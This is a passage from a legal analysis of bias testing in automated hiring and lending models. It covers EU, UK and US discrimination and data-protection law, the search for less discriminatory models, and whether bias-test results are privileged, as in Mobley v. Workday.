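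Ordinary automated shortlisting can still be lawful. In guidance on Article 22, EU data-protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract. Cutoffs that differ by ethnicity need a further legal basis. Job applicants' consent is a weak basis, for the same reasons as in bias testing, and Article 4a authorises bias correction but not staff selection.

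Article 22 also makes separate cutoffs hard to hide. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company could explain how much different data would have changed the result. The man with 68 points could therefore learn that he would have had an interview if he were a woman, which would give him evidence of direct discrimination.

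The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal bases if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human review and a way to contest the result. The older restrictions still apply to decisions based wholly or partly on special category data. A British employer can therefore automate CV screening more easily than before, but not if the cutoff depends on ethnicity.

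### Metrics that preserve bias and metrics that transform it

A company's choice of fairness metric affects how much correction it attempts. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its training records perfectly would always pass it, and "bias transforming" if such a model could fail.

In the records, managers approved 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity, because it would shortlist 100% of the approved people in each group. It would fail demographic parity, because its selection rates would be 40% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.70. If the managers were biased, the model would reproduce their bias and still satisfy equal opportunity.

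Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that most of the 20 metrics they examined were bias preserving. They argue that EU law aims at real equality, not merely equal procedures, so a company that uses a bias-preserving metric where inequality is well documented, as in hiring, should have to justify that choice. They still recommend conditional demographic disparity.

One objection to the term "bias preserving" is that the records may not be biased and may accurately show who did the job well. A second objection is that companies can satisfy a bias-transforming metric without helping anyone. The sample company could achieve perfect parity by rejecting 90 more men, leaving 210 men and the same 210 women on the shortlist. Weerts's study warns against this practice, which researchers call levelling down.

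EU law permits positive action but generally doesn't require it. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around women's family responsibilities. A company that enforced demographic parity regardless of qualifications could also breach EU law under *Abrahamsson*.

These objections matter less if the company uses a bias-transforming metric to prompt an investigation, as in the redrafted clause 2, rather than as a target.

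### Clause 3 in Europe

For releases sold in the EU and the UK, clause 3 could become:

> Before changing a release that fails clause 2, engineers record the likely cause and the evidence for it. They may use protected attributes during development to correct records, choose a better target or improve accuracy for a group. They may use a fairness constraint only with counsel's written approval and evidence that it corrects an error. The model never receives an applicant's sex or ethnicity, and the same cutoff applies to every applicant. Employers decide case by case whether to prefer an under-represented candidate over an equally qualified one.

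The table compares this position with US law. It assumes that the company already has a lawful way to hold the data.

| Technique | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for disparities | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Correcting records or the target | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, and sometimes required | Probably lawful |
| Fairness constraint in training | Disputed | Defensible if it corrects an error, risky if it only equalises numbers | The same, but untested |
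| Sex or ethnicity as an input | Unlawful | Almost always unlawful | Almost always unlawful |
| Separate cutoffs by sex or ethnicity | Unlawful | Unlawful if automatic | Unlawful |
| Human tie-break between equally qualified candidates | Risky | Lawful with individual assessment, where national law allows it | Lawful under section 159, but not as a general policy |

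## Must a company look for a less discriminatory model?

No US federal statute expressly requires a company to search for a less discriminatory model. But an employer can lose a Title VII case if a rejected applicant shows that a comparable model with a smaller disparity was available and the employer refuses to adopt it. European employers have to justify their own practice, which is difficult if nobody considered a less discriminatory one. Clause 4 of the sample policy goes further than US law clearly requires, because it commits the company to ship whichever model of similar accuracy has the smallest disparity. It does not specify how thoroughly engineers must search or what counts as similar accuracy.

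### Why a similar model usually exists

Suppose a model judges ten applicants and gets eight right. There are 45 ways to choose the two people it gets wrong, so 45 different sets of decisions are 80% accurate. Suppose also that the applicants are five men and five women, and three of each could do the job. One model might shortlist all three capable men but only one capable woman. Another might shortlist two capable men and two capable women. Both models are 80% accurate, but their impact ratios are 0.33 and 1.00.

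Several different models can often do the same task about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises because engineers make many small choices, such as which features to include, how to fill in missing data and which random numbers to start training with, and each choice produces a slightly different model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, though the improvement may be small. A model that makes few errors but has a large disparity leaves little room for improvement, because there are few errors to redistribute.

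Now suppose the company's engineers find an alternative to the current CV model that is one percentage point less accurate:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women shortlisted, of 1,000 each | 300 and 210 | 276 and 234 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correct decisions on 2,000 applicants | 1,626 (81.3%) | 1,606 (80.3%) |
| Capable people on the shortlist of 510 | 408 (80%) | 398 (78%) |

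The alternative gives 24 more women an interview, and employers meet ten fewer capable people. The loss in accuracy is one point if the company measures correct decisions and two points if it measures the share of the shortlist that could do the job. A company that allowed that share to fall by at most one point, the limit suggested for retraining under clause 3, would reject the alternative. Whoever chooses the accuracy measure therefore has a lot of influence over whether clause 4 ever applies.

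### Who must prove that the alternative exists?

At the third step of Title VII's disparate-impact test, the claimant must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Congress specified in 1991 that this showing must follow the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, which made these cases harder to win. According to Black and colleagues, the law on that date was unclear. In 1988 Justice O'Connor had written that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but that part of her opinion did not win a majority.

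Courts still disagree about how good the alternative has to be. Some require it to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC's 2023 guidance, since withdrawn, used the looser standard of "comparably effective". The one-point loss would probably defeat a claimant in a court that requires an equally good model, but might not in one that accepts a comparable model. Courts also consider cost, but it isn't decisive. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that a city did not have to adopt a costly new procedure that might not have reduced the disparity.

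The word "refuses" is also hard to apply to an employer that buys the CV model. The employer can't retrain the model and may never learn that the vendor had a better version, so it could argue that it refused nothing. The vendor chose which version to sell, so it would have a weaker argument if a court treated it as the employers' agent.

Black and colleagues propose considering the question at the second step, where the employer must show business necessity. They argue that if an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity was easy to find, the employer's model was hardly necessary. Some precedent supports them. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Richmond required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve as well with less racial impact. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, employers that validate a test should make a reasonable search for alternatives. As late as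 2006 the appeals court in St. Louis, in a case about a strength test at a food plant, made the employer show that other measures could not produce the same result.

The proposal would still leave the claimant a role, because the employer would only have to show a reasonable search, not disprove every alternative, and the claimant could win with a model the search had missed. But Congress put alternatives in the claimant's part of the test, and a court today would probably follow that text. The proposal's other hope was that the EEOC, the housing department and the CFPB would announce a duty to search, but all three have since retreated from disparate impact.

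### How engineers search

Before they see any results, engineers need to decide on the accuracy measure, the groups to compare and the loss the company will accept. They can then search in five steps.

1. They train many candidates with different features, settings and types of model.
2. They may also train some candidates with a penalty on disparity, which raises more legal questions in the US.
3. They measure each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on applicants it was not trained on.
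4. They plot accuracy against the ratio, drop every candidate that another one beats on both, and choose from those that remain.
5. They test the chosen model again on applicants nobody has used so far.

Suppose the search produces these models:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 81.3% | 0.70 |
| A | 81.2% | 0.76 |
| B | 80.9% | 0.74 |
| C | 80.3% | 0.85 |
| D | 78.6% | 0.97 |

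Model A has higher accuracy and a better ratio than model B, so B can be ruled out. Among the remaining models, a better ratio comes with lower accuracy. Clause 4 selects A with a tolerance of half a point, C with one point and D with three points. Depending on how "similar" in clause 4 is interpreted, the policy could therefore change very little or almost equalise the shortlist.

Changing what the model predicts can reduce disparities more than adjusting its settings. Black and colleagues cite a study of US tax audits in which researchers predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated. Disparities fell, and the researchers needed no new data. This supports counsel's earlier advice that the CV model should predict job performance rather than managers' hiring decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a National Fair Housing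 Alliance paper that uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type.

Searching for a less discriminatory model often takes little extra work, because engineers already run software that tries hundreds of settings to find the most accurate model, and they can add a disparity measure to it. Collecting new data is more expensive, but it can pay for itself if it makes the model more accurate for everyone.

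### Does the improvement survive on new data?

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can find a less discriminatory linear model or show that none exists. The software searches all linear models, which add up weighted features, for the one with the smallest gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers it turns away. The alternative may not turn away more good borrowers overall, or approve more bad ones, than the original model. If the software finds nothing better, the lender has evidence that no better linear model exists for that data, though a different type of model or extra features might still do better.

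Researchers ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of original model and three market conditions, and found a less discriminatory alternative every time. In one audit on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the gap between groups fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. On the fifth of the data held back to check the results, the alternative still had a smaller gap in 15 of the 18 audits.

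The error rates held up much less well on the new data. Both stayed at or below the original model's in only two of the 18 audits, or three with the half point of slack that the study allowed for some models. On a German dataset with only 1,000 borrowers, one alternative approved 62% of the people who would not repay, compared with 34% for the original, a gap too large for a lender to consider the models equivalent. The problem was less severe on the larger datasets, which suggests that small samples cause much of it.

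*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains why good results on existing data prove little. A claimant could write a rule that selects everyone in the company's old records who proved capable and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless for choosing among them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measurements alone and should ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A complicated model that a claimant built afterwards deserves more suspicion than a variant of the company's own model.

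They also test the defence that a gap is inevitable because the groups differ. In the sample company's records, 40% of the men and 28% of the women could do the job, so a perfect model would shortlist more men. Laufer and colleagues score a model by its utility, which is the share of capable applicants it selects minus λ times the share of other applicants it selects. A larger λ means that a wasted interview costs more. A model with equal selection rates and at least the same utility is mathematically possible as long as the current model's utility does not exceed

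U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who could and could not do the job, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of men and women who could. With λ = 1, the company's threshold is 1 − 0.76 × 0.12, or about 0.91. Its model selects 60% of capable applicants and about 8% of the others, so its utility is only 0.52. The "inevitable gap" defence therefore fails for this model. Engineers may still be unable to reach equal rates without losing accuracy, because the formula allows for decisions that would require already knowing who was capable.

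Companies might object instead that the search is too hard, but this objection fails if the law asks only for alternatives that are clearly better. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any better model exists belongs, in general, to a class of problems with no known fast solution. A company with full information could still get close to the best answer quickly.

Researchers trained 10,000 versions of each model, drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data and checked it on another. On census data about income, the disparity fell by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy improved slightly for one type of model and slipped for others. The researchers found no reliable improvement on data about 1,000 German borrowers.

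The chosen model often did not have the smallest disparity on new data. It did between 30% and 73% of the time on the income data, depending on the type of model, and less than 2% of the time on the German data. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often have rejected a model that later looks fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that. This matters to counsel because the search leaves a record of the rejected models.

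*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a rule for when a company that repeatedly retrains its model can stop searching for a less discriminatory one. After each round, the company calculates a high-probability upper limit on how much more it could gain by continuing. It can stop when that limit is small and show the calculation to a court.

Employers learn how well people work only if they hire them, so any estimate of a new model's accuracy for rejected applicants is partly a guess. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a condition under which one alternative model is more accurate for both groups and no more unequal throughout a range of assumptions about the missing outcomes. The alternative does not use group membership to make decisions.

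A smaller gap can also hide poor predictions. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that lending law focuses too narrowly on approval rates and prices, and should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. If few of the 24 extra women on the alternative model's shortlist could do the job, the company would have improved its ratio without helping many capable women.

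### Upstart and the argument over accuracy

The best public record of a real search for a less discriminatory model comes from Upstart, a US company whose software approves and prices consumer loans using information such as the borrower's education. In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four reports. BLDS, the statistics firm now suing the CFPB over its new lending rule, worked on Relman Colfax's monitoring team.

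The monitor found no good evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. It then tested alternative models with different combinations of variables and settings, and rejected any that created a new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It found one that would probably have worked, but by then Upstart had replaced the model under review.

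Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including a search for a less discriminatory model whenever the impact ratio falls below 0.90, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up. The monitor calculated the range within which the current model would probably perform and treated any alternative inside that range as good enough. Upstart directly measured the difference in performance between the current model and the alternative.

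The CV model's accuracy of 81.3%, measured on 2,000 applicants, has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the true figure probably lies between 79.6% and 83.0%. The alternative's accuracy of 80.3% is inside that range, so it would be acceptable under the monitor's approach. But suppose the two models disagree about 100 of those applicants, and the current model is right on 60 of them. The difference is still one point, but its standard error is only 0.5 points, so the loss of accuracy is probably real. Under Upstart's approach, the company could then reject the alternative.

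Upstart's method is better for finding out whether there is a loss. The monitor was asking whether the loss matters, which is closer to the legal question, but a range that reflects only sampling error is a poor way to answer it. With 200,000 test applicants, the range would shrink to about 0.2 points either side, and the same alternative would fail. Asking what loss the business already tolerates is more useful. The monitor noted that some lenders set a limit in advance, and suggested matching it to the decline they accept in an ordinary model. For example, a lender that tolerates a 5% drop in a performance measure before it rebuilds a model might tolerate the same drop in a fairer alternative.

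Upstart replied that its business depends on lenders and investors who care a great deal about small differences in accuracy. The monitor's estimates of the commercial effects were mixed, and it accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a company that insists on exactly equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because engineers tuned the original model to score best on that measure.

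Upstart has since developed its own search method, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the method as fairer while still assessing credit accurately. The monitor did not check the method. Upstart told the monitor that, because of the cost, it would use the method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80.

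### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. One model had scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had also trained a model on its staff's discretionary decisions, and automatically refused applicants without at least a green card.

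Earnest denied breaking the law, but its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires it to test its models every year and after events such as an update, and to record the results. Earnest must modify its models where necessary to comply with fair lending law, and stop using the college default rate and a school ranking. The settlement doesn't expressly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

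The settlement supports a duty to test a model more strongly than a duty to search for a less discriminatory one, and it binds no other company. The state relied on its own consumer protection law as well as the federal lending act, so the CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B would not necessarily end cases like this one.

### Should the law require a search?

The practical argument for requiring companies to search for less discriminatory models is stronger than the argument from the legal text. The company already has the data, code and engineers, and searching mostly takes computing time. A rejected applicant has to sue to get access to the same resources. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years to find an alternative. By then Upstart had changed its model, so a claimant might spend as long proving that there was a less discriminatory alternative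 to a model no longer in use.

Without a duty to search, companies' practices vary a lot. Black and colleagues interviewed US lenders and found that some searched thoroughly for less discriminatory models, while others mostly wrote memos justifying their existing disparities. One participant's firm often did not test ordinary models at all, partly because "we're not sure what we would change".

The main objection to requiring a search is that nobody has set how much accuracy a company must give up. A company could search for months, pick a model half a point less accurate, and learn in court that the judge wanted one a full point less accurate. The problem is worse because an apparent improvement may not hold on new data once the model is in use. Some lawyers also think choosing a model for its effect on a group is itself discrimination.

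These are good reasons not to require a company to find the least discriminatory model, since it could never be sure it had done so. They are weaker objections to a duty to make a reasonable search, keep the records and retest. Black and colleagues proposed a duty of this kind in 2024, with more effort expected where the disparity is larger. Until a court or legislature adopts it, the main reason for a US company to search is that a claimant's expert may do so later, with the benefit of hindsight.

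### The European necessity test

Alternatives come up more directly in European law because the employer has to justify the practice. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters placed six metres up, the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to check whether less restrictive measures would have prevented tampering. Other electricity companies had reportedly gone back to installing meters at normal heights. Even if no other measure would have been effective, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the harm to residents against the company's aim.

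Under that test, the alternative with 276 men and 234 women does not have to match the current model exactly. A court could decide that the employer should accept ten fewer capable people on a shortlist of 510. A claimant who can point to the disparity doesn't need to build her own model, although doing so would help.

UK law is similar but slightly less strict. In *Homer* (2012), the Supreme Court said that justification depends partly on whether non-discriminatory alternatives were available. The Court of Appeal had held in *Hardy & Hansons v Lax* (2005) that an employer need not prove that no other arrangement was possible. In *Essop*, Lady Hale wrote that a wise employer monitors the effects of its practices and tries to modify those that disadvantage a group. Her advice is not binding, but an employer that ignored it would find it harder to defend its practices in a tribunal.

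The AI Act's duty to correct bias in data, which starts in December 2027, doesn't explicitly require providers to compare models. But a company that wants to compare candidate models by ethnicity has to train and test them all before Article 4a requires it to delete the ethnicity records.

### A better clause 4

Counsel could replace the clause with this:

> Before each release, engineers compare at least 50 candidate models that differ in features, settings or type. The company decides in advance how to measure accuracy and how much of it to give up, and explains both choices. Engineers choose a candidate within that limit if it clearly reduces the disparity among applicants whose data they did not use in the search, without creating a significant new disparity for another group or predicting less accurately for the group it is meant to help. They record why they stopped searching and why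 they rejected the other candidates.

The figure of 50 is a choice, and a company with a large disparity should try more. The wording "clearly smaller" lets engineers keep the current model when the difference could be due to chance, which the original clause did not allow. In the US, counsel should approve the switch in writing before release, as with retraining under clause 3.

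## Who may see the results of bias testing?

Regulators can usually see the results of bias testing, an applicant who sues can see some of them, and the public sees little beyond what the company chooses to publish. Under clause 5 of the sample policy, the legal department keeps the results and the company publishes a summary. Storing the results with lawyers doesn't make them confidential, though. US courts let companies withhold some bias tests from opponents in a lawsuit, depending on who designed the test and why.

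### What privilege covers in the US

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. If counsel emails the product owner that the release with a ratio of 0.70 would be hard to defend, a woman who sues over her rejection normally can't read the email.

She can still get the facts, because legal privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, but the authorities remained free to question the same managers about the payments. Likewise, if a court requires the sample company to state how many men and women its model shortlisted, the company can't refuse on the ground that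 it has already given those numbers to its lawyers.

Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than the privilege in that an opponent can obtain the facts in such a document by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect the lawyers' own opinions more closely.

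The test in clause 2 fits neither protection well. The company runs it before every release, whether or not anyone has threatened to sue, and uses the result to decide whether to ship. That is a business purpose, and the federal appeals court that covers California looks at the primary purpose of a communication. The company has a much better claim to confidentiality if a rejected applicant's lawyer writes to it and counsel orders a new analysis to prepare a defence.

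### The order in Mobley v. Workday

The most detailed US ruling on this question is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a lawsuit in which rejected job applicants accuse the hiring-software company Workday of discrimination. The plaintiffs asked for records showing which group each person in Workday's evaluation data belonged to, and Workday replied that "no such data exists". They also asked for its internal audits. Workday claimed privilege and said that even the underlying data was work product because its lawyers had curated it.

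In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday produce the code, results and underlying data from its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused in an order filed on 29 May.

The plaintiffs had argued that code and data are engineering products, not communications with a lawyer. They also thought regulation, not counsel, had dictated how Workday tested, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, which the law firm Houston Harbaugh wrote for lawyers who defend employers. Workday answered with a declaration from one of its in-house lawyers. The declaration said that Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, that the purpose of the testing was to obtain legal advice, and that Workday had never sent the results to a regulator. It also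 said that only people who needed the material to give that advice could see it.

Beeler accepted this as "more than mere direction by its attorneys". She distinguished *Upjohn* because it concerned what employees had told lawyers, while in this case the lawyers had assembled a data set. She relied instead on *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in Georgia. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis isn't privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking.

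A company can waive privilege through its own conduct, and the plaintiffs argued that Workday had done so by promoting its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes Beeler's answer that invoking the "mere existence" of testing outside the lawsuit does not waive privilege. Workday had not used the results in court to show that its tools are unbiased. If it does, it will probably have to produce them.

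The plaintiffs also complained that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Beeler did not treat this as a waiver, and she would not order Workday to produce data that the plaintiffs had not shown it controlled.

Finally, they argued that Workday had given an external auditor the 2023 test data for Spotlight, a feature it acquired with the company HiredScore. Beeler rejected this too, but it is the argument most likely to succeed in another case. A company that voluntarily shows privileged material to an outsider usually gives up the attorney-client privilege, unless counsel needs the outsider's help to give legal advice. Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, draw the same lesson from the order and warn that companies may also lose protection by delegating tests to consultants.

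Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs its EEO-1 reports, which count its staff by race and sex, and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices discrimination by federal contractors. She considered these documents relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff.

The judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts with them gave it no right to obtain that data on demand. Meanwhile, some of the employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday for it.

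### How far the order reaches

The plaintiffs asked Judge Rita Lin, who presides over the case, to review the order. On 24 June she called it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law" and left the privilege ruling in place. According to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026), one question was sent back for reconsideration: whether Workday possesses its customers' data simply because the data is on its servers. In July the court again said no, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing.

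This is one magistrate judge's discovery order, and it does not bind other courts. Lin's approval adds some weight, but she was mainly checking for clear mistakes rather than deciding the question afresh.

Other judges have been less willing to accept claims of privilege over AI material. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the order with a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant failed to protect 31 documents he had generated with the chatbot Claude. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as a business document although lawyers had apparently been involved. An engineer who asks a consumer chatbot to explain a bad impact ratio should therefore assume the conversation could be used in court.

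The reasoning about data also has a weak point. Withholding a lawyer's selection of records does little harm if the other side can get the raw records and run its own test. But here the raw records are spread across Workday's customers, and the data the plaintiffs have obtained so far doesn't include applicants' ages. If Beeler had treated the tests only as work product, the plaintiffs could have argued that they had a substantial need for the facts in them, but attorney-client privilege has no such exception.

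The sample company couldn't rely on the order to protect its 0.70 result. Beeler was protecting choices that might reveal what Workday's lawyers were worried about. Comparing men's and women's selection rates at every release doesn't reveal lawyers' concerns, because clause 2 already requires it. Houston Harbaugh doubts that a company can run routine compliance tests and claim privilege after somebody complains.

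### Duties to keep and disclose

Several laws require companies to create or keep records that outsiders can read.

| Law | What the company or its customer keeps or discloses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates, impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown | Anyone, until at least six months after the employer last uses the tool |
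| California's employment rules | Applicant records, and data that enters or leaves an automated tool, for four years | State investigators, and claimants in a lawsuit |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years | Market regulators, and equality bodies that need it |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The data protection impact assessment | The data-protection authority, on request |

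New York City requires an independent bias audit, so the auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool. An employer can't easily claim that the published audit is confidential legal advice, but it can ask counsel to commission a separate analysis before the audit. Many lawyers would recommend this because the employer then learns about a poor impact ratio before the auditor does.

A published ratio also doesn't explain individual decisions. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* points out that a vendor could pass a test on a whole population and still be unable to reconstruct one decision. A woman who asks why the model rejected her in March needs the model version, the employer's settings and her score from March, but an audit summary contains none of these.

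California's rules discourage secrecy about bias testing, because a company that wants a court to give it credit for good testing has to produce the tests. It can't tell the jury that it tested every release and then withhold the results as privileged.

CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if an employer has not kept adverse-impact data, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing data. It also advises employers to negotiate ownership of their applicant and scoring data, and access to bias test results, before they sign with a vendor. Employers have a strong reason to do so, because Workday's privilege keeps its tests from its customers as well as from the plaintiffs. Strydom notes that an employer can't count on the vendor's testing to defend its own decisions.

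### The self-test privilege in lending

US lenders have a privilege made specifically for discrimination tests. Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1996. If a lender meets the conditions, neither a government agency nor a borrower suing under the Act can obtain or use the results:

- The lender runs the test voluntarily, to check its own compliance with the Act.
- The test creates new information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other records.
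- The lender takes appropriate corrective action if the test shows that it probably broke the law.

Lenders lose the protection for their test results if they publish them or use them as a defence. Borrowers can always learn that a test took place, and they can obtain the loan files.

The classic example of a privileged self-test is a mystery-shopper test, in which a lender sends a Black and a white tester with matching finances to the same branch and compares how staff treat them. This qualifies because it creates new information. Running a credit model on last year's applications doesn't qualify, because the approvals are already in the files. Estimating each applicant's race from a surname and address probably doesn't qualify either, since both come from the application. The privilege therefore doesn't cover the kind of test that matters most for AI. A lender that asks applicants to state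 their race for a self-test has a better claim to the privilege, at least for the answers and what it learns from them.

Title VII contains no privilege for employers' bias testing. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court ordered a university to disclose colleagues' confidential assessments of a professor who had been refused tenure, partly because Congress had not created a privilege for them. Some companies have asked courts to recognise a general privilege for honest self-criticism, and most courts have declined.

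### Regulators' access in Europe

From December 2027, the sample company will have to give market regulators its technical documentation on request. This documentation must include its discrimination metrics, so the company can't comply if it keeps all its bias testing inside the legal department. If it learns that a system already on the market has caused unlawful discrimination, it may also have to report this as a serious incident, normally within 15 days.

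Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies access to the documentation, directly or through the market regulator, when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, they can ask the regulator to arrange a technical test. Two directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 also require them to give equality bodies effective access to information in discrimination inquiries.

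A rejected applicant doesn't get the file herself, because the authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. She can complain, but there may be no investigation. She can also ask the company for her own data under the GDPR, which should reveal her score but not how the model treated other women. Under *Meister*, a national court may count it against the company if it refuses to give her any information, but it isn't clear whether the court may do the same when the company validly claims privilege.

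Data-protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, including an impact assessment. In the UK, the ICO can't use an information notice to obtain a lawyer's advice to a client about data-protection law. The company should record the facts and its decision in the assessment but leave out counsel's memo, because including it would put legal advice into a document the company must hand over.

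### Akzo Nobel and in-house lawyers

In Europe, the protection can depend on who employs the lawyer. In 2003, European Commission officials investigating possible anti-competitive practices searched the premises of two chemicals companies, Akzo Nobel and Akcros. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house lawyer at Akzo Nobel, who was a member of the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged because in-house lawyers depend financially on their employer and have close ties to it, so they lack the independence of an outside lawyer, whatever professional rules they follow.

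Earlier case law also limits this privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, so an email from the company's New York law firm would be unprotected in such an investigation too.

*Akzo Nobel* governs the Commission's competition investigations. The Court left investigations by national authorities to national law, and national authorities do most of the enforcement of the GDPR, equality law and the AI Act's rules for hiring systems. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2013 that in-house lawyers there keep their privilege if their employer has guaranteed their independence in writing. Swedish in-house lawyers can't belong to the bar and generally have no privilege. However, the Commission enforces the AI Act directly against makers of general-purpose models. A court might apply the *Akzo Nobel* rule in those cases, but the question is undecided.

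English privilege law treats in-house and outside lawyers alike, but it takes a narrow view of who the client is. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated only a small unit of the Bank of England as the lawyers' client, so documents that other employees had prepared for the lawyers were not privileged. A data scientist's bias report to counsel could be unprivileged for the same reason, unless its dominant purpose was to conduct a lawsuit that the company reasonably expected. Workday's arrangement may therefore protect much less in an English court than it did in San Francisco.

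### Does secrecy lead to better testing?

The argument for confidentiality is that companies will look harder for discrimination if the results can't be used against them. The Supreme Court justified attorney-client privilege similarly in *Upjohn*, reasoning that lawyers can't give good advice to clients who hide things from them. The interviews with practitioners about cautious legal departments support the argument a little.

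There is less evidence that protecting test results from disclosure changes what companies do. Lenders tested their models mostly because of examiners, and they seem to have made little use of their self-test privilege.

Keeping test results privileged harms the people the system rejected. Suppose the sample company's lawyers find the ratio of 0.70 in a privileged test, and the company ships the release unchanged while its website states, truthfully, that it tests for bias. Under the reasoning in the Workday order, a rejected woman might never learn the figure unless she rebuilt it from employers' records. The lending privilege is fairer than attorney-client privilege because it depends on whether the company fixed anything, though it covers too few tests.

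Massachusetts's equal pay law takes a third approach. An employer has a defence against a claim if it has reviewed its pay in good faith within the past three years and can show reasonable progress in closing gaps between men and women. The employer must prove what it did to use the defence, so it has a reason to disclose the review. A similar rule for hiring models would probably help applicants more than a broader privilege, but legislators would have to define reasonable progress, which is at least as hard for models as for pay.

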